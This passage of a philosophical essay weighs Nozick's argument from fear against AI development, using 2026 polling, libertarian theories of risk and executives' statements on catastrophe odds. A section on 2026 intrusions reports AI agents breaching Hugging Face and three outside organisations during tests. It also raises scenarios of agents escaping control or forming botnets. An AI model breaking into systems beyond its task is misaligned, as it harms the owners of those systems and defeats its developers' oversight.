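- Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years.
- Reuters and the polling company Ipsos found that 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society in a poll that ended on 20 September 2026. In August the figure was 36%.
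- Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which was little changed from March.

A researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger of extinction during the period the Reuters/Ipsos figures cover, and 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. But if the August sample was about as large as September's, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. Quinnipiac's figures suggest that the summer's events did not greatly change how people expected AI to affect their daily lives, although someone can become more worried about extinction without expecting their daily life to get worse.

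Fear of AI would better support Nozick's argument if it were not confined to a few unusual people. Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and tools on reasoning, studied 16 concerns about AI and found that demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned people were. It also found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, but later polls suggest that it does matter. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious in September, compared with 29% of Republicans.

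### Evidence of people living in fear

YouGov's April survey comes closest to asking about fear itself. Respondents chose from a list all the words that described how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%). Only 23% chose "scared", and 14% chose "overwhelmed". Women were more likely than men to choose "scared" (27% to 19%).

About twice as many people were concerned as scared. The 23% who were scared may overstate fear of a catastrophe, since someone scared of losing her job could choose the same word. YouGov's result also doesn't show how often people are scared, which matters a lot under Adler's method of pricing fear by the day. In a country of 100 million adults, 23% is 23 million people. If each has one day of fear a year, priced at $2, their fear costs $46 million a year. If each has 100 such days, it costs $4.6 billion.

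Chapman University asks people directly whether they are afraid in its annual Survey of American Fears. The 2026 edition, which surveyed 1,221 adults online between 7 and 21 April, included questions about AI for the first time. The Greek news site Gazzetta reports in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics and 49.7% of it harming the economy.

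Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, pointed out that fear of AI ranked above fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill, which stood at 51.8%. The difference was 0.1 points, or about one respondent. Fear of AI harming the economy ranked below fear of both the illness and the death of a loved one.

Another reason to doubt that Chapman's respondents live in fear is that their most common fear was corrupt government officials, at 61.1%. Few people lie awake because of corrupt officials, or would feel much relief if one moved away. For many respondents, "afraid" probably meant that they thought something was bad and likely to happen, which is closer to belief or worry than to the state of Nozick's acquaintance.

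People also expect AI to affect society more than their own lives. In YouGov's April survey, 46% expected its effects on society to be negative, but only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. While 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, only 19% thought the same of their own lives. Nozick's acquaintance is afraid for his own arm. A person who thinks AI will mostly affect other people may be sincerely worried about them, but she has less reason to fear for herself.

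People's actions might be better evidence of their fear than their answers to pollsters. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among the two issues that mattered most to them, although about a quarter thought it likely to cause human extinction. The other 94% were not necessarily calm, since a frightened voter may think that politicians can do nothing about AI, or may have a more urgent problem, such as paying the rent. The poll also came before the summer's incidents. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for the magazine, worried that it might take a crisis to make voters care more.

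A participant in an online discussion of YouGov's 2023 poll, *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, made a similar comparison with climate change. More than half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, but there had been no huge surge in support for European green parties, which suggests that people can hold alarming beliefs without doing much about them.

The use of AI is weaker evidence, because even a terrified person has little reason to give it up when one person stopping would not make human extinction any less likely. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI, while 51% used it for research. Survey results also differ on whether users are less afraid. In Chapman's survey, 46% of those who used AI at least weekly were afraid of it harming politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. But in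 YouGov's earlier survey on extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did.

Some people have changed their plans because they believe in AI catastrophe. The Anthropic researcher, for example, gave up his job. But a researcher at an AI company is not a typical member of the public, and a person may resign out of conviction without being especially frightened.

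Most people have no such decision to make. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. He compared AI with the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Such helplessness may intensify fear, but it can also produce resignation, and Theusch's remark could reflect either.

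Psychologists have developed scales to measure anxiety about AI, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone fears a catastrophe. The scale by Wang and Wang (2022), for example, has 21 statements about four kinds of anxiety, including anxiety about learning to use AI and about losing work to it.

A general anxiety questionnaire comes closer to Nozick's idea. Doctors often use the GAD-7, which measures how often in the past two weeks a person has felt nervous, been unable to stop worrying, or felt afraid as if something awful might happen. Researchers could ask the same questions about AI, and ask whether people had put off having children or stopped saving for retirement because of it. Before mentioning AI, they would need to find out what people had been worrying about, because an anxious person may otherwise blame AI for anxiety that had other causes.

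Current evidence supports the claim that some people are scared of AI, perhaps a quarter of American adults by their own account, but it does not show that many of them live as Nozick's acquaintance did.

### Fears of different things

General questions about AI mix fears that matter to Nozick's argument with fears that do not. YouGov's April survey separated some of them:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
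|---|---|---|
| Misleading fake video and audio | 63% | 18% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 23% |
| Manipulation of human behaviour | 53% | 27% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 52% | 23% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 27% |

Extinction is the worst outcome in the table, but fewer people are very concerned about it than about any other. This is not what Sunstein's idea of probability neglect would predict. Many respondents seem to have worried less about extinction because they thought it less likely than a fake video. The comparison is a little rough, because every respondent was asked about extinction but saw only ten of the other outcomes.

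Fear of losing work is widespread and growing. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Fewer people fear for their own jobs. In YouGov's survey, 36% of employed people were concerned that they would lose their job or have their hours or pay reduced because of AI, and only 14% were very concerned.

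The fear of losing a job to AI does not count in Nozick's argument, however strong it is. Theusch told reporters that his main concern was a future of driverless trucks running day and night along the interstate. A haulage company that replaces him with a machine that costs less does not cross his boundaries, just as a supermarket does not cross a grocer's boundaries by competing with him. Theusch may have a good claim to government help, but the argument from fear does not support it.

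Answers to a question like Pew's, about whether people are more concerned than excited, cannot be used in the argument as they stand, because some of that concern is about job loss, which Pew notes was already among the main reasons for concern in 2021. If half of the 23% who told YouGov they are scared of AI were thinking only of their jobs, less than 12% would be scared for other reasons.

Fear of deception is harder to classify. A criminal who uses a cloned voice to trick a woman out of her savings commits fraud, which even Nozick's minimal state forbids. A politician's misleading advertisement may annoy her just as much without taking anything that belongs to her. YouGov's question about fake video and audio covers both. In a separate March survey about technology in general, YouGov found that 84% were concerned about its effects on misinformation and 76% about its effects on government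 surveillance. Childs's objection to Nozick applies to surveillance, since the people who frighten the public may be those meant to protect it.

Questions about losing control of AI vary as much as questions about extinction. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of 1,004 registered voters polled from 28 February to 2 March 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. YouGov found more concern when it asked about less human oversight, but a respondent could have been thinking of something like a bank letting a computer reject loans.

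When pollsters ask people to choose, more say they fear humans misusing AI than AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September found the same order, although most people worried about both. The distinction matters to Nozick's argument because someone who uses AI to attack people crosses their boundaries in a familiar way. Fear of him is a reason to punish him, but restricting the company that built the system requires a further argument.

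In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". Nozick also wrote about crossing boundaries, but he meant violating individual rights, which the respondents were hardly thinking of. The survey's phrase can cover anything from designing new organisms to blurring the line between people and machines, and 64.4% agreed that AI would make it too difficult to say what is human.

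### Whether warnings increase concern

People who want restrictions on AI often warn of extinction, so it is useful to know whether their warnings work. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, drew attention to its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits.

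Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more in any case. The result shows that warnings can influence what people say they are worried about, but not that anyone was still worried a month later or that a year of such headlines would make people apprehensive. The concern may still be well founded, since an accurate warning should also make people more concerned.

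The question itself may have a similar effect. In the discussion of YouGov's 2023 poll, one participant argued that the wording of its question about extinction probably biased the answers. Asking people how concerned they are brings the danger to mind and prompts them to form a view about it. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about any technology ending the human race, 41% were concerned. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned about AI doing so. Since AI is a technology, the broader question should have produced at least as much concern. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that people were reporting a settled fear.

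### Fear if compensation were certain

Nozick's argument requires that people would still be afraid even if they were sure of full compensation, and none of these polls tests that. Some present fears would probably disappear. A translator who was sure of her full salary until retirement might stop worrying about AI, or she might still dread losing work she enjoys. A man who fears that someone will put his face in a pornographic video might well still dread the humiliation, whatever the payment.

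Researchers could test this for many harms. They might tell a randomly chosen half of their respondents that a reliable fund would fully compensate anyone harmed by a cloned voice or a leaked medical record, then compare how afraid the two halves were. The fear would resemble fear of assault if the promise made little difference, but the harm would look more like the loss of the car in Nozick's example if the promise removed most of the fear.

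Respondents could not imagine being fully compensated for extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the money. Their fear of it therefore cannot pass or fail Nozick's test in the usual way.

The polls also do not show how much a restriction on AI would reduce fear. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought that slowing down AI development would be a good thing, but they did not say how much less afraid a slowdown would make them. Someone who believes that another country would keep developing AI anyway might favour a slowdown and feel no safer after it.

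## Whether building advanced AI threatens anyone's rights

Nozick's argument gives no reason to penalise a company for building AI unless building it crosses somebody's boundary or risks doing so, however frightened people are of it.

A developer trains an AI system by adjusting the numbers inside a program, on computers it owns or rents, until the program performs tasks well. This does not look much like an assault. Leaving aside disputes over whether the developer had permission to use other people's writing, it has touched nobody's body or property. If it then switched the computers off for good, nobody could claim to have been injured. Any catastrophe would come from something the system did, or something a person did with it. So the question is whether people have a right not to be exposed to that risk. Nozick admits that he does not know where such a right would begin.

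### The missing threshold

Nozick asks how slight the probability of a harm can be if imposing it is still to violate someone's rights. One possible answer is that the cutoff falls as the harm gets worse. Let *p* be the probability that an act harms a person and *h* the size of the harm. The act violates her rights if

*p* × *h* ≥ *v*,

where *v* is a fixed value, the same for all acts.

The difficulty is to find *v*. When a harm is certain, *p* is 1, so *v* cannot be larger than the smallest harm that violates someone's rights. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so *v* can be no more than a penny. Suppose that a death counts as a harm of $10 million. An act then violates a person's rights if it exposes her to a chance of death of

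$0.01 ÷ $10,000,000 = one in a billion.

This would probably forbid much ordinary driving, and the cutoff is even lower for a pin worth less than a penny. Raising *v* to $100 would allow driving, but then stealing $99 would violate nobody's rights.

The same difficulty arises for pollution. *Does the non-aggression principle prohibit all pollution, including industry, driving, and flashlights?* points out that stealing a nickel from a piggy bank is as much a theft as stealing $100, so a theory that prohibits aggression absolutely seems to prohibit blowing smoke at people too.

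Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way for the natural-rights tradition to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. He suggests in a note that starting from probabilities may be a mistake. A theory based on other considerations could forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm, but he adds that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory theory of this kind.

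How much the gap matters for AI depends on the probability of catastrophe. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected harm to each person is $10. Releasing it would violate everybody's rights with a cutoff of a penny and nobody's with a cutoff of $100. At a probability of 10%, the expected harm is $1 million each, and the choice of cutoff hardly matters. Evan Hubinger's estimate was above 10%, but it covered all AI over a decade, not one company's system.

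If ten companies build advanced AI, each may add too little to the danger to frighten anyone, even though people fear what the ten are doing together. Nozick's remarks about collections of risky acts apply here. Somebody has to decide which acts are valuable enough to permit. Nozick says a society might allow mining and trains but forbid compulsory Russian roulette, even if the game is no more dangerous to a passer-by than they are. In a state of nature, nobody is entitled to make that choice for everyone else.

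### Three ways to treat a risky act

Without a threshold, Nozick lists three ways to treat an act that risks crossing a boundary:

- Prohibit it, and punish anyone who does it even if it turns out to cross no boundary.
- Permit it if the person who does it compensates those whose boundaries it actually crosses.
- Permit it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk, whether or not he harms them.

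Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 people to a one-in-100 chance of an injury that would require $2,000 in compensation. If the owner pays only the injured, he can expect to pay ten people $2,000 each, or $20,000 in total. If he instead pays everyone $20 for the risk, the total is the same, and the 1,000 people can pool the money to compensate the ten. Nozick thinks paying everyone is fairer, but that measuring each risk and making all the payments would be enormously cumbersome. Paying only the injured is easier to administer but works badly for deaths.

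Compensating everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe would mean compensating everyone alive. Paying eight billion people $5 each would cost $40 billion, plus the cost of finding them and agreeing on the sum. If a developer did pay enough to cover people's fear as well as the risk, the argument from fear's premise that the fear goes uncompensated would be false.

Nozick also discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. Each person accepts some danger from other drivers, for example, and gains the freedom to drive. Nozick objects that a child who dies from such a risk never receives a comparable benefit. Fried's bargain fits AI even less well, because hardly anyone can train an advanced system, so most people would be accepting the danger in return for a freedom they could not use. They might gain in other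 ways, such as from better medicine, but that is a different bargain, and nobody has asked them to agree to it.

Nozick is more lenient about actions that only risk crossing someone's boundary than about actions certain to cross it, and Rabinowitz sees no reason for the difference. In Rabinowitz's example, Luke wants to protect his house from termites with a chemical that is certain to kill his neighbour Matthew's tomato plants. On Rabinowitz's reading, Nozick would require Luke to agree a price with Matthew before using the chemical, or not use it. If the chemical might kill the plants but isn't certain to, Matthew may stop Luke only if the risk is great enough to cause uncompensated fear, and he must then compensate Luke for any disadvantage. Yet in both cases Luke has a legitimate purpose and any damage is a side effect.

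Rabinowitz thinks it matters more whether someone crosses a boundary as a means to his end or as a side effect. An attacker needs his victim, whereas an AI company doesn't need anyone to die to sell its product. In this respect, AI development belongs with driving and pollution rather than with assault. This distinction doesn't make the risk acceptable, but it means the case for prohibiting assault doesn't automatically apply to AI.

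The distinction between certain and possible boundary crossings is also less clear when many people are involved. If 100 million people use a system, it may be practically certain that one of them will use it to defraud somebody, even though each person's chance of being the victim is small.

### Whether fear can turn a risk into a boundary crossing

Nozick thinks the case for compensating everyone put at risk is plausible if imposing a risk is itself a boundary crossing, "perhaps because it is apprehended and hence imposes fear on the other". If fear is the reason, an AI developer could cross the boundaries of the people it frightens even if its system never harmed them.

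Put this broadly, the suggestion makes the argument from fear circular. Breaking someone's arm crosses a boundary whether or not anyone fears it. But if fear were enough to make an act a boundary crossing, then requiring a crossing would not rule out any act that people fear. The grocer's dread of the new supermarket would make its opening a crossing, and the same dread would then be a reason to prohibit it.

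A narrower version avoids this by counting fear only if people are afraid of something that would itself cross their boundaries and the act really makes that more likely. The grocer's fear of losing customers doesn't count, because she has no right to keep them. Someone who fears that an AI system will kill her fears an obvious violation of her rights.

But even the narrower version makes a person's rights depend on what she knows and how nervous she is. A company that kept a dangerous experiment secret would cross nobody's boundary until people found out about it. A release that endangered everyone equally would cross the boundaries only of people who were scared of AI.

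Nozick's remark that a low probability may dissipate fear suggests a way to fill the gap he left. Perhaps a risk violates people's rights once it is large enough to frighten them. This would explain why ordinary driving is permissible. However, the experiments that Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe suggest that fear can be a poor guide to probability. A vivid account of human extinction, at odds of one in a billion, might frighten someone who is not afraid of a much greater risk from a faulty gas boiler.

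Fear therefore cannot settle which risks violate people's rights. It can make a wrongful risk worse for those who know about it, but the case that the risk is wrongful must rest on other grounds.

### The stricter libertarian view

In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), Rothbard would allow force only against overt aggression. He writes that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" to justify force, not "vague and future". In his view, a man may not shoot a stranger across the street just because he thinks the stranger's angry look signals an attack.

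How sincere the man's fear is doesn't matter either. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), Rothbard discusses *Courvoisier v. Raymond* (1896), in which a storekeeper threatened by a rioting mob shot a plainclothes policeman who was coming to help him. The jury found for the policeman, but an appeals court reversed the verdict because the storekeeper had made a reasonable mistake. Rothbard sides with the jury, since the policeman had not attacked anyone.

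He accepts that waiting for an overt act leaves people more exposed to attackers, but replies that it also makes them safer from frightened neighbours who might strike first. He thinks the law can only move risk from one person to another, not reduce it overall.

By this standard, training an AI system is permissible no matter how many people fear it, because a catastrophe that may happen in ten years, in a way nobody can specify, is a vague and future threat.

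Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, make an exception for some weapons. They would ban private nuclear bombs in cities because nobody could use one there without killing innocent people. They consider nuclear power stations, aircraft and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses legitimate because these are not weapons, even though a power station could also kill innocent people if it blew up. An AI company would presumably be in the same position as the virus laboratory, unless it was building a weapon.

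If a man says he keeps his bomb only to contemplate it, Block and Block answer that if anyone's subjective view counts, it is the view of the neighbours whom the bomb threatens. Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, object that a nervous neighbour could then decide that nobody may own a semi-automatic rifle. They also argue that merely possessing a bomb cannot violate anyone's rights, and that acquiring one is not an imminent attack. The objection about nervous neighbours applies equally to Nozick's suggestion that a risk crosses a boundary because people fear it. Fegley and Dominiak's own view avoids this problem but has a serious drawback, since it allows a man to keep a nuclear bomb at home unless he has agreed with his neighbours not to.

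The distinction between weapons and other things is hard to defend to someone who lives next to a leaking virus laboratory. Block and Block defend it by pointing out that a ban on everything dangerous would ground all aircraft. That is a good reason to permit some risks, but it doesn't show that every risk from something other than a weapon is permissible.

Rothbard's rule works best when there is time to respond. A man who sees a raised fist can still duck or hit back, but if the first overt act is the release of a virus, the right of self-defence comes too late to help. Rothbard also can't claim that restricting one person merely moves risk to another. He denies that anyone can measure overall risk, so he can't know that the total stays the same.

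This does not mean that every conceivable disaster justifies force. Rothbard is right that people have used remote dangers as an excuse for coercion. It is hard to find a rule that would stop the leaking laboratory without also stopping every activity that somebody can imagine going wrong.

### What users do with an AI system

Nozick offers such a rule in a later discussion of preventive war. Under the usual doctrine, a country may strike first at a neighbour that is about to attack, but not at one that is merely growing stronger and might attack some day. Nozick denies that this difference depends on probability. If the neighbour were spinning a roulette wheel with a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of war, the country could defend itself, but it could not attack a neighbour for arming, even if the probability of eventual war were the same.

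Nozick suggests that the difference is whether the harm depends on a further wrong decision. The neighbour at the roulette wheel has already done everything necessary for the harm to occur, while the neighbour that is arming still has to decide to attack. He tentatively concludes that people may prohibit wrong decisions, and dangerous acts that require no further wrong decision, but not acts that merely make a later wrong decision more likely.

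Suppose a company releases an AI system, and a man uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The break-in depended on the man's decision, so Nozick's rule seems to protect the company. Nozick recognises that the rule, as first stated, would also protect someone who published the plans of banks' alarm systems. He avoids deciding whether people may prohibit acts that clearly serve only to help wrongdoers. A general-purpose AI system has many legitimate uses, so it is not such a case, but a program useful only for breaking into hospitals' computers might be.

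Rothbard goes further in *The Ethics of Liberty*, holding that a man who tells a crowd to burn and loot is not responsible at all if they do it, because each member of the crowd chose freely. Nozick rejects the idea that one person's responsibility reduces another's. He writes that responsibility "is not a bucket" that empties as people take their share, and if two people murder a third together, each may receive the full punishment.

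Punishing someone who misuses an AI does not by itself clear the developer. But Nozick is writing about people who try to get others to do wrong, and a developer that forbids misuse and tries to prevent it is doing the opposite. Holding that developer responsible would require a further principle about carelessly making crimes easier, which Nozick doesn't provide.

### What AI agents do

An AI agent can break into a computer without any person deciding that it should. Nozick's rule then protects the developer only if the agent's choice counts as a further wrong decision, which would make the developer like the publisher of the alarm plans. Otherwise, the developer is like the country that has set the roulette wheel spinning.

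The roulette wheel is the better comparison, at least for current systems. Nozick's rule is about decisions by people, whom others can hold responsible. An AI agent has no assets to pay compensation with, and there is no settled way to punish one. Treating its choice as the wrongful decision would protect the developer and leave the victim with nobody to claim against.

Kinsella and Tinsley's definition of aggression in *Causation and Aggression* could have the same result. They define it as human action that intentionally violates, or threatens to violate, the physical integrity of another person or their property. An AI agent isn't human, so it cannot be an aggressor in this sense, and a developer whose agent breaks into a bank against the developer's wishes may not have intended any violation. Taken strictly, the definition implies that nobody has aggressed against the bank.

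Rothbard's views on liability lead to a different answer. He rejects the legal doctrine that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, because he thinks individuals are responsible only for their own actions. If an AI agent were like an employee, its developer might owe nothing for a break-in the developer had not ordered. But an agent, unlike an employee, can't answer for what it has done, so it is more natural to treat it as a machine that somebody has set running. Rothbard holds that a man who shoots at an attacker and accidentally hits a bystander must pay the bystander. By the same reasoning, whoever set the agent running would have to pay for the break-in.

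When an AI agent crosses a boundary set by someone's rights, the party that knowingly risked the crossing could be the developer or a customer. If a customer asks an agent to book a room and it breaks into the hotel's database to get a discount, the customer has not knowingly risked crossing the hotel's boundary. The developer more plausibly has, if it knew that its agents sometimes did such things.

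Liability of this kind still begins only after an injury. Nozick allows prohibition only if there is a "high enough probability" of a dangerous boundary crossing, which again leaves the threshold unspecified. He considers the objection that people who wait may later be too weak to defend themselves. He answers that they may still have to wait if the other side has good reasons for what it is doing and has not committed itself to any later wrong. This answer assumes that the other side can still decide to do no wrong, so it would not help a developer that was about to start a system it could not stop.

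### The intrusions of 2026

AI agents crossed people's boundaries several times in 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed in July that intruders had attacked its systems. OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and published an account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in August. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

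Entering a company's computers without its consent crosses the company's boundary, whether a burglar, a programmer or an AI agent does it. The agents were still in testing, so the intrusions did not depend on a member of the public misusing a product. They show that a developer can put other people's property at risk before it sells anything.

Computer intrusions are not clear examples of public wrongs in Nozick's sense. If a company were certain of full compensation for the damage and lost business, its owners might regard an intrusion much as Nozick regards the loss of his car. A patient whose medical records were on the computers might still dread their exposure, however much she would be paid.

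The intrusions are some evidence for the fear of catastrophe, because many accounts of how AI could cause one begin with agents escaping their developers' control. How much they should change a person's estimate depends on how surprising they would be if no catastrophe were coming. Suppose someone put the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 and thinks such intrusions are twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Her estimate should rise to about one in 500. If she expected intrusions in either case, because software often fails and the tests involved hacking, her estimate should hardly change.

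An agent that can break into a company's computers is also far from being able to kill most of humanity. To do that, it would need the means, and people would have to fail to stop it. The intrusions are therefore much better evidence that AI agents will break into more computers than that they will cause a catastrophe.

These disclosures also make it harder for developers to call the next intrusion an accident. A company that later runs a similar test without better safeguards knows that it might well cross somebody's boundary.

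## Whether the argument from fear applies to AI catastrophe

Even if building advanced AI risks crossing people's boundaries, Nozick's argument justifies prohibiting it only if people would dread the harm even when sure of full compensation. Their fear must also come from a general permission to build AI and go uncompensated, and a prohibition must make them less afraid. Nozick had assault in mind, which happens nearby and which victims usually survive, whereas an AI catastrophe could begin in another country and might leave no survivors.

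### Extinction and compensation

Nozick uses the argument from fear only for harms that money could compensate. Just before he introduces it, he notes that a system that lets people injure others if they pay compensation afterwards would in effect forbid injuries that nobody can compensate, since nobody could meet the condition. He therefore doesn't need fear to explain why people may not kill one another.

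Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A proposal to kill everyone and compensate them afterwards would make no sense, whether or not anyone feared it.

But AI developers are doing something that might kill people, not proposing to kill them. A rule against every act that could cause an injury impossible to compensate would forbid driving, since any car journey could kill a pedestrian. So the impossibility of compensation explains why killing is forbidden, but not which risks of death are forbidden.

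Nozick considers a way of paying people for such risks. Whoever imposed the risk would pay the estate of anyone it killed, and people could sell the right to this payment while they were alive. If the payment were $10 million and a woman's chance of dying were one in 10,000, a company might give her up to $1,000 for the right. Nozick thinks people might find this reasonably satisfactory in advance, although it would not fully compensate those who died. This scheme could not work for extinction, because neither the company that bought the right nor anyone who owed it money would survive. Nobody would therefore buy the right, however likely the catastrophe was.

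Some catastrophes would leave survivors. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who talk about "doom" from AI mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. If a catastrophe killed 1% of the world's 8.2 billion people, courts might still exist, but compensation at $10 million a death would total $820 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. If humanity lost control of society, people might be alive to receive compensation but have no way to make anyone pay it. For practical purposes, nobody could compensate people for these catastrophes either.

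Fear still adds something to the point that the dead cannot be compensated. The town that permits assault has both victims and people who escape, whereas with extinction either everyone is a victim or nobody is. If extinction never happens, billions of people may still have spent years dreading it, and a developer that has to pay only for injuries will owe them nothing. Their fear would be a real loss even if AI turned out to be perfectly safe.

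This loss may be small beside the danger itself. Suppose someone would pay $50 a year to be rid of her fear, and her death counts as a harm of $10 million. If *p* is the chance that AI kills her in a given year, her fear is the larger loss only when

*p* × $10,000,000 < $50,

which means a chance below one in 200,000. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm is $100,000 a year and her fear hardly affects the total. If it is one in ten million, the expected harm is $1 and her fear is 50 times as large, but critics can then reasonably object that she is far too frightened. Fear thus contributes most to the case against AI when it is hardest to justify.

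Estimates of the danger range from very low to nearly certain. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Anyone who agrees with Yampolskiy doesn't need the argument from fear, while those who side with LeCun will probably think the fear excessive.

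A defender of the argument could reply that fear is at least observable. A woman who has no idea how likely extinction is can still know that she lost ten nights' sleep over it. Her loss is easier to establish than the danger, but that doesn't make her fear a good enough reason to penalise anyone.

### A costly cyberattack

The argument adds more when the loss is limited. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on the dangers of moving too fast. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same name, quotes Amodei's estimate that this could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

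If the damage came to $300 billion, money could compensate for much of it, but the company responsible might not have enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion. Nozick wondered whether people who cross boundaries could insure against owing more than they have. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors the harm from a catastrophic incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. The warning appears in the prospectus for its sale of shares, which became public on 26 October 2026.

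People may therefore fear a cyberattack because they doubt that anyone would compensate them. That is a good reason to make developers hold more money or insurance, but it does not make the attack a public wrong in Nozick's sense. We can apply his test by supposing that governments had set aside the $300 billion and would settle every claim in full within a week. A shopkeeper who could not take card payments for ten days would recover her lost profit and might not dread the attack. But a man with a broken hip would probably still dread lying in a hospital whose computers had stopped working, even if he were sure of being paid for every hour of pain.

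Fear could justify a penalty, on top of compensation, for cyberattacks that cause pain or expose people's private lives. It would not justify a penalty for lost sales if guaranteed compensation would remove shopkeepers' worry. Most large cyberattacks would cause both kinds of harm, so a legislature could not easily write separate rules for each kind.

### Executives who state the odds and carry on

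The closest counterparts in AI to the stranger who says "I may break your arm" are executives whose companies continue to build a technology that they say could cause a catastrophe.

Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) records two examples. On 17 September 2025, Amodei said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance they would go "really, really well". In July 2025, after his company xAI released Grok 4, Elon Musk said AI would most likely be good, but that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%.

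In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic asked investors for money to continue building advanced AI and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but it gave no percentage.

These statements are warnings rather than threats, because no executive wants humanity to die, whereas the stranger would break the arm deliberately. The executives therefore don't show the contempt that Wolff thinks makes crime so hard to bear, although people may still resent being put in danger without being asked. But fear doesn't require a threat. If the stranger said he was testing a machine in the street that had a 25% chance of breaking the acquaintance's arm, and that he was doing his best to prevent it, the acquaintance would still have a miserable month.

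Amodei has since become less willing to give a number. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that in September 2026 he said a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice". He thinks the chance of disaster is very low if companies and governments make the right choices, and could be higher than his critics fear if they don't. This view is plausible, but it makes his position more like the stranger's, because the acquaintance is also waiting for someone else's decision. Amodei could answer that the stranger decides alone, while decisions about AI belong to the whole industry and to governments.

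The stranger also offers $2,000. None of the executives' statements came with an offer to compensate anyone for the risk or the fear.

Charging companies for their warnings would be a mistake, however. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains that American companies that want to sell shares to the public must disclose the risks. If Anthropic had to pay everyone its prospectus frightened, it would have a reason to tell them less, which would not reduce the danger to them. Any charge should therefore depend on what a company builds.

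According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but argued that the higher it rises, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. If he is right, some public fear may help keep people safe. The fear would still be unpleasant, but there would be a reason not to reduce it without also reducing the danger.

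### What it would cost to pay everyone

Nozick allows that a very rich man might compensate everybody he frightens. AI companies have far more money than most announcers, but they may frighten far more people.

OpenAI's annualized revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The figure is unconfirmed. Divided among everyone alive, it comes to

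$50 billion ÷ 8.2 billion people ≈ $6 each.

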